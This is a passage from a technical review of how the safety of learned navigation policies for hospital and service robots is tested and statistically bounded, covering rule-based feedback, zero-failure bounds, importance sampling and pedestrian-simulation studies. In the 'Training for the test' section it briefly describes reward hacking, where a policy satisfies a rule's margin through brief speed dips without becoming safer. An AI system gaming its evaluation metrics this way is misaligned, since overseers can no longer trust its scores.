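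1. If the robot turns sharply, it must return to gentle turning within 50 time steps and keep to it for at least five. The purpose is to reduce wear on the wheels.
2. It must reach the goal within 800 time steps.
3. If it comes within 0.5 m of an obstacle, it must be at least 0.5 m away again within 50 time steps.

The first policy had trained for 500 runs, which was too few, and it behaved unsafely. After the regulator's feedback, the designer added a small penalty for abrupt changes in turning and raised the penalty for being close to obstacles. The policy then trained for a few hundred more runs. The table gives the results before and after this retraining, from 100 runs of each policy.

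| Rule | Runs that kept it | Average margin | Worst violation | Average violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No long sharp turns | 9% → 36% | −0.01 → −0.005 | −0.03 → −0.03 | −0.01 → −0.01 |
| Goal in time | 18% → 54% | −0.40 → −0.14 | −1.66 → −0.88 | −0.48 → −0.31 |
| No lingering near obstacles | 45% → 67% | 0.02 → 0.10 | −0.23 → −0.22 | −0.14 → −0.13 |

With 100 runs each, gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but their cause is less clear. The first policy had too little training, and the study includes no comparison policy that trained for the same extra time with the old penalties. The extra training alone might have produced some of the improvement, without any feedback from the regulator.

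The study reports an average rise of 43.8% in rule satisfaction across six rules, three of them from a video game, but the gains in its tables average 39.5 percentage points. The published average seems to rely on a caption that gives the gain for sharp turns as 53%, whereas the table shows a rise from 9% to 36%, or 27 points. Both averages show an improvement.

The result on the physical robot is also doubtful. The study's summary reports a 27% improvement in smooth navigation on a real TurtleBot3, the same gain as in simulation. But the description of the real trial gives no satisfaction rates and shows only one path for each policy, which is not enough to support a percentage. The trial also used an arena a quarter of the size of the simulated one and ran the robot at half the speed. The retrained robot took the smoother path, although it turned more often than in simulation, so the trial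 usefully demonstrates that the retrained policy works outside the simulator.

The retrained policy still broke each rule in at least 33% of its runs. It reached the goal in 87 of 100 runs. The other 13 ended in a collision or ran out of time, but the study does not report how many did each. None of its three rules forbids a collision, and a robot that hits an obstacle still satisfies the third rule if it backs away within 50 steps. By contrast, *Logic-Guided Socially-aware Robot Navigation World Model* (2025) includes explicit rules on collisions and on keeping a suitable distance from people, with more distance for some activities.

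### Averages and rare events

The average margin is misleading for the lingering rule. Before retraining, the policy broke this rule in 55% of runs, but its average margin was still positive because the other runs kept the rule by large enough margins to outweigh the violations. On the scale that Sakano and colleagues used for this robot, an average of 0.02 counts as good performance. The worst violation barely changed with retraining. Before retraining, its margin was −0.23, which means that the robot spent more than 50 steps within 27 cm of an obstacle. After retraining, that distance was 28 cm.

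Reporting the worst violation separately is therefore essential, but the regulator also has to act on it. The recommendation to analyse unusual cases applies only when the worst violation is much more severe than the average violation. If only one run breaks the rule, the two scores are equal and the recommendation doesn't apply. This happened in the racing video game, where the retrained policy obeyed the rule about staying on the track in 99% of runs and both violation scores were −19. A hospital robot that behaved well in 99 runs and pinned a patient against a wall in the next could be missed in the same way. An assessor should examine the recording of every severe violation, whatever the averages are.

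Recorded runs cannot show how a policy handles a situation that never occurred in them. Sakano and colleagues state that ROVER does not address rare events or coverage, meaning whether the runs include the situations that matter. Every simulated robot run started in the middle of the same kind of arena. The results would include a child stepping out of a doorway only if the testers had put a doorway and a child in the simulation.

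Other methods look for failures deliberately. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) survey programs that vary the surroundings in a simulator until the system breaks a rule. The margin helps here because it shows which of two passing runs came closer to failure. A search program can keep changing the child's starting point or walking speed to lower the margin, and stop when the margin turns negative. *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (2023) applies rare-event sampling to such rules, and its method also works on a robot whose software the tester cannot see. These searches could supply ROVER with harder runs. As with a gradient search, failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists, and statistical methods are needed to determine what a long series of successful runs can support.

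### Training for the test

ROVER uses the same rules twice, first to advise the designer and then to score the retrained policy. This is a sensible way to improve a policy, but the second score is weaker evidence of safety than the first, because the designer has changed the training to raise it. A higher score on the lingering rule shows that the robot now lingers less, not that it has become safer in ways nobody measured.

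The problem is worse when a rule has a loophole. If a designer rewarded a policy for its margin on the corridor rule, the policy could learn to make the brief dips in speed, which take less time than driving slowly past a patient. Manganaris and colleagues list this kind of behaviour, called reward hacking, among the known weaknesses of training by reward. The designer in the ROVER study changed general penalties for turning and closeness instead of rewarding the margins, so the policy is less likely to have exploited the exact wording of the rules.

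An assessor could keep some rules and test situations secret until the final scoring. For the corridor robot, the designer might know the speed rule but not that there is a test of how closely the robot follows people with walking frames. If the retrained policy also improved on the secret test, the improvement would be more convincing. The assessor would need a new test after each round of feedback, because the designer would then know about the old one. Some rules cannot be secret, since a designer has to know that the robot must not hit anyone.

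### Choosing the rules

Someone has to turn a wish such as "be careful around patients" into thresholds and time limits. Sakano and colleagues did this by hand and acknowledge that the translation can be ambiguous. For example, the choice of 1.5 m in the corridor rule affects every score, but no recording can show whether 1.5 m is enough, which is a question of validation.

People are also poor at noticing what a formal rule permits. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people, some of them experts, whether sets of rules in signal temporal logic would always make a simulated player win a simple grid game. They were right 45% of the time. They did worst when the rules allowed the player to lose, and failing to notice this is the mistake that matters most for safety. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Translating the formulas into English or decision trees made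 no significant difference.

In a follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) had some participants construct example runs before answering, much as the doorway collision tests the corridor rule. The 55 participants were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and constructing examples did not help significantly. The rules contained 43 to 97 symbols, so they were harder to read than a single corridor rule, but a hospital would need many rules that apply together. A search program could look for runs that satisfy all the rules and still end in contact with a person. It would have found the doorway collision quickly if its simulator had included doorways and children.

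## Counting runs without failure: what statistics can support

Solvers and written rules can expose failures, but measuring how often failures happen requires counting them over many runs or hours. The count of serious injuries will, with luck, be zero, and a short calculation then gives the highest failure rate consistent with that record.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a robot fails in each run with the same unknown probability $p$, whatever happened in earlier runs. The probability of $n$ runs without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large, a long clean series would take remarkable luck. The usual convention is to rule out every value of $p$ that would make the clean series less than 5% likely. The largest value left is the 95% upper limit:

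$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the rule of three is $-\ln 0.05$, or 2.996, rounded. The exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 2.95% after 100 runs without failure and 0.30% after 1,000. Corsi and colleagues' five best policies had no collisions in 100 trials, but that record alone is still consistent with a collision rate as high as one in 34 runs.

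The 95% describes the method. Someone who uses this method to set limits for many robots will set them too low at most one time in 20. The 95% is not the probability that a particular robot's failure rate is below its limit.

For a robot that works all day, hours are easier to count than runs. If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, and the upper limit on $\lambda$ is about $3/T$. NASA (2023) gives the same formula for life tests of electronic parts. The two robots that Macenski and colleagues drove round a university building had no collisions in 22.8 hours, so the upper limit on their collision rate is about 0.13 per hour, or one collision every 7.6 hours.

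### A fleet of 100 robots

Suppose an operator wants to claim fewer than one injury per 100,000 hours. Setting $3/T$ equal to that rate shows that the operator needs 300,000 hours without an injury. One robot working 12 hours a day would take about 68 years to reach that total, and 100 robots would take 250 days. Pooling their hours is valid if the robots all have the same constant injury rate.

If the robots injure one person in that time, 300,000 hours are no longer enough. The limit becomes the rate at which the chance of seeing at most one injury is 5%. With $m = \lambda T$ as the expected number of injuries, the equation is

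$$e^{-m}(1+m) = 0.05,$$

which gives $m = 4.74$ and a requirement of 474,000 hours. The multipliers in the table come from NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute. The last column is the probability that robots with a true rate of one injury per 300,000 hours, three times better than required, would pass.

| Injuries allowed | Multiplier | Hours needed | Days for 100 robots | Chance that the better robots pass |
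|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 300,000 | 250 | 37% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 474,000 | 395 | 53% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 630,000 | 525 | 65% |

Most fleets that are three times safer than required therefore fail the shortest test. NIST recommends choosing the number of allowed failures before the test. If the operator plans for zero injuries but extends the test to 474,000 hours after one occurs, a fleet with a true rate of one injury per 100,000 hours has a 7.6% chance of passing either the original or the extended test, which lowers the confidence from 95% to about 92%.

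Even a pass is a modest result. At one injury per 100,000 hours, this fleet would injure someone every 83 days on average. The true rate may be far lower, but 250 days without an injury are not enough to establish that.

### Clusters, quiet corridors and unreported injuries

The calculation makes four assumptions, none of which is safe indoors: that runs are independent, that the software stays the same, that the buildings and people in the test resemble those the robot will encounter later, and that somebody notices every injury.

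Failures tend to come in clusters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several causes. A system can keep receiving inputs from a range it handles badly, its internal state can remain corrupted after an initial failure, or its surroundings can become steadily more demanding. A hospital robot that loses its position on the map may fail on every run until someone resets it, and visiting hours can make navigation harder for a whole afternoon.

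Suppose a robot completes 20 runs a day for 50 days without a failure. If the runs are independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.3% of runs. If each day's conditions determine whether all 20 runs succeed, there are only 50 independent observations, and the limit is a failure on 5.8% of days.

Salako and Zhao also find that a clean record can sometimes give less confidence than a record with a few failures. A good robot would produce a long series of successes, but so would a robot that works for months and then fails repeatedly. An isolated failure followed by a quick recovery makes the second kind of robot less likely. When the assessor starts with too little confidence in the system, further success can lower that confidence, and the testing is futile.

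Hours spent away from people make the safety record look stronger than it is. If each robot spends only four of its 12 daily hours near people, only 100,000 of the fleet's 300,000 hours provide much evidence about injuries, and the limit for those hours is one injury per 33,000. Pooling hours across sites can also hide a dangerous site. If ten of the 100 robots work on children's wards, they account for 30,000 hours, which supports a limit of only one injury per 10,000 hours there.

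A missed injury has a similar effect. If staff hear about only half of all injuries, the fleet needs 600,000 hours without a reported injury to support the same claim. Knightscope's 25,000 miles without a reported incident would support a limit of one incident per 8,300 miles if the reporting was complete. A single unreported incident would change that to one per 5,300 miles. Minor injuries are the easiest to miss, since a visitor with a bruised ankle may go home without reporting it.

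### After an update or a move

Strictly speaking, a retrained policy is new, so its count of operating hours starts at zero. If the developer updates the fleet every 90 days, each version collects 108,000 hours. Even with no injuries, that supports only a claim of at most one injury per 36,000 hours, so the operator can never make the original claim for any version. Reaching 300,000 hours between updates would take 278 robots.

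Discarding all the old evidence seems wasteful, because the brakes, the bumpers and the lid over the soup have not changed. Evidence about them still applies as long as the new policy uses them in the same way. A policy that passes closer to people will rely on the emergency stop more often, so the old hours of operation are weaker evidence of how well the stop protects people.

NIST suggests giving earlier hours less weight when engineers doubt that those hours apply to the present system. At half weight, 300,000 hours before an update would count as 150,000, and the fleet would need another 125 injury-free days. The weight is a judgement, however, and any weight is too high if retraining has introduced a dangerous new behaviour.

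Conservative Bayesian inference makes the judgement more explicit. The assessor states a confidence $\theta$, before testing, that the failure probability meets a strict engineering goal $\epsilon$. The method then considers every set of prior beliefs consistent with that statement and uses the most pessimistic. After $n$ clean, independent runs, the confidence that the failure probability is below a required limit $b$ is at least

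$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

If the goal is one failure in 1,000 runs and the required limit is one in 100, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence in the goal needs 83 runs without failure to reach 95% confidence in the limit. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs 326, and one who starts with 10% needs 569. Retraining that cuts the assessor's confidence from 90% to 50% therefore adds 243 runs. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, take the same conservative approach to estimating the probability that the software will complete a given number of future runs without failing, which a hospital may find more useful.

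Salako and Zhao describe related work on carrying evidence over to a replacement system or a new environment, provided there is reason to believe failures will be no more likely there. A developer might compare an updated policy with the old one in the same simulated runs. A new building is harder to compare because its doors, floors and visitors differ in ways nobody has listed. The number of buildings then matters more than the number of hours. If a fleet has worked in five randomly sampled hospitals without an injury, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of similar hospitals where an injury would occur in the same period is 45%.

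### A cart, a drone and 99% confidence

Simulated runs are easy enough to repeat after every update. In statistical model checking, a program draws random starting conditions and disturbances, simulates a run for each set and checks whether the run meets the requirements. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) combined this check with training and then tried the policies on two physical machines: a cart on a rail that had to reach a commanded position while balancing a pole, and a four-rotor drone that had to fly to commanded points. Neither machine was a service robot, and the tasks did not involve people.

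The procedure has five steps:

1. Use a simplified model of the machine to calculate a region of starting states (positions, angles and speeds) from which a conventional controller is provably stable.
2. Train a policy on a sample of these states by making random changes to its weights and moving towards the changes that work best.
3. Test the policy on new random scenarios. A run fails if it breaks a limit, such as the pole leaning more than 46°, or earns too low a score.
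4. If any run fails, add it to the training set, retrain the policy and restart the test from scratch.
5. If no run fails, enlarge the region and repeat until no larger region passes.

The team set both the tolerated failure probability and the risk of a wrong verdict at 1%. A pass therefore means, with 99% confidence, that the policy fails in at most 1% of scenarios from the region. The zero-failure bound would require 459 runs without failure to support the same claim. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo do not say how many runs they used, but Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) report well over 1,000 consecutive runs in *SMC-ES* for the same method and settings. They also checked 25 published policies for simulated walking robots against safety requirements such as not falling over, and 19 failed.

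The final regions were 6.14 times larger than the mathematically certified ones for the cart and 224 times larger for the drone. The cart's state has four dimensions and the drone's has 12, so if these figures compare volumes, both regions grew by about 57% per dimension. Policies trained with four versions of a standard reinforcement learning method all failed the check, although their training had converged. They broke a limit in 2.55% to 20.2% of scenarios for the cart and 5.26% to 54.05% for the drone.

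Repeating the test until a policy passes weakens the stated confidence. Each test has up to a 1% chance of passing a policy that fails slightly too often. Across 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is as high as 18%. This risk is limited to borderline policies, since one that fails in 2.55% of scenarios has almost no chance of completing 459 runs without a failure. A developer who keeps retraining a corridor robot until it passes should still use a stricter test each time.

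On the physical cart, the policy trained with artificial sensor and motor noise settled within 1.2 to 1.7 seconds from three starting positions, while the certified conventional controller took 19 to 20 seconds. The noise-trained policy also worked with a powerful fan blowing at the cart. On the drone, in a flight cage with motion capture, the noise-trained policy followed the course more accurately than the other two controllers. The conventional controller failed when the fan was on.

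These trials measured speed and accuracy, not a failure rate. If each of the cart's six test conditions was a single run, six successes support only an upper limit of 39% on the failure probability, far above the 1% verified in simulation.

The policies from the first stage of training had passed the statistical check for the smaller region. Yet the cart policy trained without noise could not stabilise the pole when the team deployed it, and neither drone policy completed its course in a more realistic simulator. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo conclude that a large verified region is essential for moving to a real machine. That may be right, but two machines are little evidence for a general rule. The failures do show that 99% confidence about one simulator can be a poor guide to what happens outside it, even without the added problem of simulating people realistically.

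A failure rate of 1% would be too high for a hospital, because a robot that makes 40 trips a day could fail every two and a half days. A computer could simulate the 300,000 clean runs needed to support a failure rate of one in 100,000, but the result would apply only to the simulator.

Simulated and real trials can be combined by running the same trials in both, measuring the average difference and using it to correct a much larger set of simulated runs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this for robot arms and obtains tighter limits than real trials alone when the simulator predicts reality well. The method would help less with rare injuries, because even if 50 paired trials show no difference, simulation and reality could still differ in one trial out of 17.

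### Making rare failures common

Most runs in a plain simulation are uneventful. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) estimates the probability that a robot following a planned path will collide. With $m$ simulated runs and a collision probability $p$, the relative error of a plain estimate is about $1/\sqrt{mp}$. Estimating a 1% collision probability with a relative error of 10% therefore takes 10,000 runs. Estimating a one-in-a-million failure probability with a relative error of 1% takes $10^{10}$ runs, according to *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022).

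Importance sampling needs far fewer. The tester makes dangerous situations more common than they are in reality and then gives each run a weight to correct for this:

$$w = \frac{\text{probability of the situation in the building}}{\text{probability of the situation in the test}}$$

Suppose a child steps out of a doorway in one run out of 1,000, and the robot hits the child in 10% of those runs and never otherwise. The true collision rate is one in 10,000, so 1,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no collision at all. The tester instead makes the child appear in half of the 1,000 runs and records 50 collisions. Each has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, and the estimate is

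$$\frac{50 \times 0.002}{1{,}000} = 0.0001,$$

which is the true rate. The relative error is about 14%. Plain simulation would need roughly half a million runs to do as well.

The tester decided how often the child appeared, so the 50 collisions do not imply a collision rate of 5%. With the same policy, the tester could have produced 100 collisions, or none, by changing how often the child appeared. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) avoids this problem by modeling how likely each situation is in operation separately from how often the search tries it. A search that looks only for the worst runs, like those suggested for ROVER, provides no weights. The designer can use its failures to decide what to fix, but nobody can calculate a rate from the number of failures.

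The accuracy of the weights also depends on how well the tester knows how often each situation occurs. If the child actually appears in one run out of 100, the collision rate is ten times the estimate, and the simulated runs would not reveal the mistake. If the tester leaves patients with walking frames out of the simulation, the estimate will not include injuries to them.

Long runs are also difficult because the weights from each step multiply. If a tester doubles the probability of a particular movement at each of 20 steps, a run containing all 20 movements has a weight of about one in a million. A few runs with larger weights can then dominate the estimate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) adapts the exaggeration to the situation at each step. On four test systems,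 its estimates of failure probability were more accurate than those from plain sampling and earlier forms of importance sampling.

### Rooms the robot has never seen

A developer who trains a policy in 1,000 rooms can measure how well it does there, but the figure will overstate how well it does in new rooms because training has fitted it to those 1,000. The developer can use PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") to calculate how much to deduct from the figure before making a claim about new rooms. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) applied the theory to a simulated wheeled robot avoiding obstacles, and *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (2020) applied it to a mobile robot steering round tables and chairs. In the later study, the policies reached the goal in 65.4% of new simulated rooms before the training stage that produces the guarantee.

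The theory applies to a collection of policies. At the start of each run, the robot draws one at random from a probability distribution. Call the distribution $P_0$ before training in the $N$ rooms and $P$ afterwards. With confidence $1-\delta$, the average success rate in new rooms is at least the average in the training rooms minus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

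The KL term measures how far training has moved the distribution, so the more closely training fits the rooms, the larger the deduction. Even if the distribution has not moved, the deduction at 99% confidence is almost 20 percentage points with 100 rooms and 6.6 points with 1,000 rooms.

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) uses a slightly tighter version for a four-legged robot that navigates by camera. One trained policy steers the robot toward the goal, and a backup policy takes over when a trained estimate of future clearance falls too low. The researchers trained both policies in 500 simulated rooms with random furniture, then adjusted the goal-seeking policy in 1,000 simulated rooms with realistic layouts. For the physical test, they chose ten places in a Princeton University building and ran the robot three times in each.

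| Result | Guaranteed minimum | New simulated rooms | Real rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal, with backup | 70.1% | 78.6% | 76.7% |
| No collision, with backup | 70.8% | 79.4% | 86.7% |
| Reached the goal, without backup | 29.7% | 36.6% | 43.3% |

The guarantee held in every row, and the backup policy more than doubled it. But a guaranteed minimum of 70.8% of runs without a collision allows collisions in up to 29.2%. The real trials support a rate only slightly better than this, since four collisions in 30 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 28%, even assuming the runs were independent. They probably were not. In three runs the robot did not collide but failed to finish, and all three were in the same room.

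The guarantee also assumes that new rooms come from the same distribution as the training rooms. Hsu and colleagues chose real places that resembled the simulated layouts. They acknowledge that a useful guarantee takes at least a few hundred training rooms, which is why their "lab" was a simulator. A developer with 1,000 more rooms could test the finished policy in them instead. A success rate of 78.6% there would support a minimum of about 75.6% at the same confidence, higher than the 70.1% guarantee. PAC-Bayes is worth using when rooms are scarce, because developers can use the same rooms for training and for the guarantee. The rooms in this study contained furniture but no moving people, so the guarantee does not cover collisions with them.

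## Testing among simulated and real people: a leg-sensing robot

Designers of a simulation with people in it must decide how those people move, what they notice and whether they make way for the robot. The collision rate depends on these decisions. Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, took unusual care over how people move. They trained a policy among simulated people with moving legs, then ran it on a small robot among real people.

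### Two shins and a hidden shoe

Most mobile robots with a flat laser scanner carry it 10 to 20 cm above the floor. At that height the beam hits people's shins, so a walking person appears as two small clusters of points that move alternately. The shoe is below the beam and reaches 20 to 30 cm further forward, so a robot that measures 25 cm to someone's leg may already be touching their toes.

The policy receives a scan of 216 distances, measured all around the robot up to 12 m away, and the two previous scans. It also receives the goal's position and the robot's speed. The three scans span 0.3 seconds, in which a person walking at 1.3 m/s advances 39 cm, so they contain enough information to estimate which way each leg is moving. The first layers of the network detect leg-like shapes in each scan, and a later layer compares the scans.

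This design needs no separate program to track people, and tracking was the weak point of the check by Liu and colleagues. But an engineer cannot look up whether the policy has detected a person and where it has placed that person.

### How simulated people walk

Most simulated pedestrians follow some version of the social force model, which Helbing and Molnár published in 1995. It treats a walker as an object pushed by imaginary forces. Jafari, Tsai and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot*, use a form that amounts to

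$$\vec F = m\,\frac{\vec v_{\text{des}} - \vec v}{\tau} \;+\; \sum_j \alpha\, e^{-d_j/\beta}\,\vec e_j \;+\; \sum_k \alpha_b\, e^{-d_k/\beta_b}\,\vec e_k.$$

The first term pulls the walker towards the goal at the desired velocity $\vec v_{\text{des}}$. The second pushes the walker away from every other person or robot $j$ at distance $d_j$, and the third pushes it away from walls. The constants set how strong each push is and how quickly it fades.

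Suppose an 80 kg man wants to walk at 1.3 m/s but has slowed to 1.0 m/s. With $\tau = 0.5$ s, the goal pulls him forward with a force of 48 newtons. A robot straight ahead pushes him back, with $\alpha = 1{,}000$ newtons and $\beta = 0.4$ m. At 1.5 m the push is 24 newtons, so he still speeds up. At 1 m it is 82 newtons and he slows down, and at 0.5 m it is 287 newtons and he brakes hard. If the robot stands slightly to one side, part of the push is sideways and he walks round it.

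Vaglio and colleagues used a version that also turns the body gradually, and added feet. In their simulator, LegNav, one foot stays planted while the other swings forward. The laser detects the legs but not the shoes, and touching a shoe counts as a collision.

The simulated gait is still approximate. With the published settings, a simulated person walking at any speed from 0.75 to 2.5 m/s covers 71 cm every two steps. Most adults cover about that distance in one step, so the simulated people take roughly twice as many steps as real people.

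Vaglio and colleagues trained the same network among simulated people modelled as plain discs and among simulated people with legs. When tested among people with legs, the policy trained with discs had a success rate of 73.1%, compared with 95.1% for the policy trained with legs. They conclude that realistic legs are essential in training. The comparison also shows that a policy can do much worse when the people it meets differ from those it was trained on, and real people differ from both kinds of simulated people.

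### PPO, SAC and TQC at different speeds

The study trained the network with three reinforcement learning algorithms. Each trains an actor, which chooses the movements, and a critic, which estimates the future reward.

- PPO collects new runs with the current policy and limits how far each update can change it.
- SAC reuses stored experience and adds a bonus for varied movements, so that the policy keeps exploring.
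- TQC extends SAC with critics that predict a range of possible future rewards and discard the highest. If the predictions for a movement are 2, 5, 8 and 40, dropping the 40 lowers the average from 13.75 to 5.

TQC's pessimistic value estimates should in principle suit a task where overestimating an action's value causes collisions. PPO needed about ten times as much simulated experience as the other two algorithms, but all three finished training within 41 minutes on one graphics card.

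The reward encourages the robot to give way. When someone is within 1.5 m and no more than 45° to either side of its heading, the robot earns a reward for slowing to 0.1 m/s or less and a penalty for driving faster. The tests used six layouts that did not appear in training, including an S-shaped corridor and a row of rooms joined by narrow doorways. The table gives the results with top speeds drawn at random between 0.2 and 2.0 m/s. Its last row shows results for the dynamic window approach for comparison.

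| Controller | Reached goal | Active collision, or hit an obstacle | Passive collision | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.1% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| SAC | 88.3% | 10.1% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| TQC | 82.8% | 14.6% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| PPO, trained with discs | 73.1% | 24.5% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Dynamic window approach | 77.7% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 20.1% |

Vaglio and colleagues also tested seven top speeds separately. TQC reached the goal in more than 90% of runs at 0.2 m/s but in fewer than 80% at 2.0 m/s, where its active collision rate peaked near 20%. SAC's collision rate rose slightly at intermediate speeds. PPO's success rate stayed high throughout, partly because the policy used less of the available speed as the limit rose. Its few timeouts came at 0.2 m/s, a speed at which the robot can travel no more than 15 m in the 75 seconds allowed per run.

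The results at high speed are the least likely to carry over to a real robot because the study's equations of motion assume that the robot changes speed instantly. At the braking rate of 1.5 m/s² that Liu and colleagues assumed, a robot needs 1.33 m to stop from 2.0 m/s, which is only slightly less than the distance at which the training starts to reward stopping.

The dynamic window approach had the fewest collisions, but it ran out of time in a fifth of its runs. When someone was within 1.5 m in front of it, it was at or near a standstill 64.5% of the time, which Vaglio and colleagues attribute partly to freezing. The figure for PPO, the best learned policy, was 32.4%, so it kept moving about two thirds of the time that a person was this close. It may often have been steering round them, but a hospital would want to know how fast it was moving.

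### Active and passive collisions

A collision with a person counts as active if the robot is moving faster than 0.1 m/s and the person is in the zone where the robot should give way. All other collisions with people count as passive. This distinction is meant to separate collisions that the robot causes from those in which somebody walks into it.

The boundary between active and passive collisions is rough. Suppose a man is 60° from a robot's heading when it cuts across his path and his foot strikes its side. The collision is passive because of that angle, even though the robot drove in front of him and its laser covers the full circle. The Pocheon accident would probably count as active because the boy was in front of a moving robot, even though he was looking the other way. The Knightscope collision was passive according to the company's account but active according to the mother's.

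The distinction also shapes the policy, which in training loses 50 points for an active collision, 9 for running out of time and only 3.5 for a passive collision. The penalty for arriving late is therefore larger than the penalty for contact with somebody's foot at the robot's side. But the type of collision makes little difference to an elderly patient who trips over the robot.

The 3.3% active collision rate published for PPO includes collisions with walls and furniture, so it is not the rate of hitting people. Adding the passive collisions shows that the robot and a person touched in at most 4.2% of runs. *PixelNav* (2025) divides collisions by whether the obstacle was in the camera's view at the moment of contact. This division does not establish blame, but it helps an engineer decide whether to work on the policy or the sensors.

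### When people cannot see the robot

LegNav has a setting called ghost mode, in which the simulated people do not react to the robot. The social force model does this by leaving the robot out of the sum of pushes. Vaglio and colleagues trained their policies in ghost mode, so that the robot had to do all the avoiding, and switched ghost mode off for the tests.

Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, did the same for the same reason. Their system, JESSI, also steers from laser scans, but part of its network estimates each person's position and speed, which an engineer can inspect. In the first of two sets of tests, the main version reached the goal in 94.2% of runs, hit an obstacle in 1.8% and never hit a person.

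That last figure is less impressive beside the other results, because all ten controllers in that test hit a person in at most 1.1% of runs. One of them, a simple network, hit obstacles in 12.6% of runs but people in only 0.2%. Part of the gap may come from the reward, which penalises hitting a person ten times as heavily as hitting an obstacle. The other likely reason is that people can step out of the robot's way.

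The second set of tests hints more strongly that people can hide a robot's errors by avoiding it. Van Der Meer and colleagues represented the fixed obstacles as people standing still. Two older learned policies, CADRL and SARL, hit one of these in 36.3% and 20.0% of runs respectively, but neither ever hit a moving person. The researchers attribute this to the perception software sometimes failing to recognise people who stood still. Even if they are right, the moving people may have hidden other errors by avoiding the robot. A patient waiting for a lift also stands still and may not step aside.

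Testing each policy with the robot visible and invisible to simulated people would show how much it relies on their cooperation. Neither study reports results with an invisible robot. The collision rate in such a test would overstate the everyday risk, since people in most corridors do make way, but it would better reflect the risk when someone is looking at a phone.

In *SNAP*, Wolfram, Roth and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a four-legged robot among simulated pedestrians who slow down for it only with a set probability. With 13 pedestrians in the area, the robot reached its goal in 84.4% of runs when they walked at 0.5 m/s, but in only 45.2% when they walked at 1.3 m/s. The failures include collisions, timeouts and stepping onto forbidden ground. Although 1.3 m/s is an ordinary walking pace, most of the study's other tests used people who walked at 0.5 to 0.8 m/s.

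Recordings of real people avoid the need for a walking model, but the people in them cannot react to the robot. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) built a simulator from first-person videos of city walks. Its policy succeeded in 92.6% of runs. When the researchers replayed the path of the person filming, the simulator registered a collision with a pedestrian in 21% of runs. That person presumably bumped into people far less often, so many of the simulator's collisions must come from reconstruction errors or strict collision criteria.

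### Eight principles for robots among people

A collision rate covers only part of how a robot should behave around people. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) proposes eight principles.

| Principle | What it asks of a corridor robot |
|---|---|
| Safety | Do not harm people, other robots or the building |
| Comfort | Do not cause annoyance or stress |
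| Legibility | Move so that people can tell where you are going |
| Politeness | Be considerate, for example by not cutting people off |
| Social competency | Follow local customs, such as which side to keep to |
| Understanding others | Predict what people will do and accommodate it |
| Proactivity | Take the initiative when both sides are waiting |
| Contextual appropriateness | Weigh the other seven to suit the situation |

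A robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor may put speed ahead of politeness, but a delivery robot in the same hospital should not.

Software can count collisions, but measuring comfort directly requires asking people how they feel. Vaglio and colleagues measured the robot's distance from people, how smoothly it turned and how often it gave way, which are reasonable substitutes for people's opinions in a simulator.

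Francis and colleagues set three conditions for experiments with real people. Researchers should protect everyone present, with a safety layer or a person ready to stop the robot. They should respect participants' privacy, time and consent. They should also know beforehand what they want to learn, because a trial exposes people to risk.

Operator takeovers make collision rates harder to interpret. In the pavement trials of *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026), an operator took over whenever the robot came too close to a pedestrian or an obstacle. The researchers reported interventions because they considered collision and success rates less informative under these conditions. For example, two trials could both have no collisions even though the operator intervened 40 times in one and never in the other.

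The test setting also matters. Volunteers in a laboratory know they are in an experiment, while staff in a building where a robot works every day get used to it. Francis and colleagues relay reports that people who manage robots forgive the robots' mistakes more readily than newcomers do. A field study among passers-by is the most natural but the most expensive and potentially the most dangerous.

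### Comfort in a hallway

In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) asked 32 volunteers to walk towards a robot in a hallway 3.2 m wide and pass it. After each of 480 runs, the volunteers rated comfort, smoothness, distance and speed from 1 to 5. The robot had no trained policy and steered by social forces, as though it were a pedestrian. The results are therefore useful for deciding how to measure comfort, but they don't show how comfortable people are with learned navigation.

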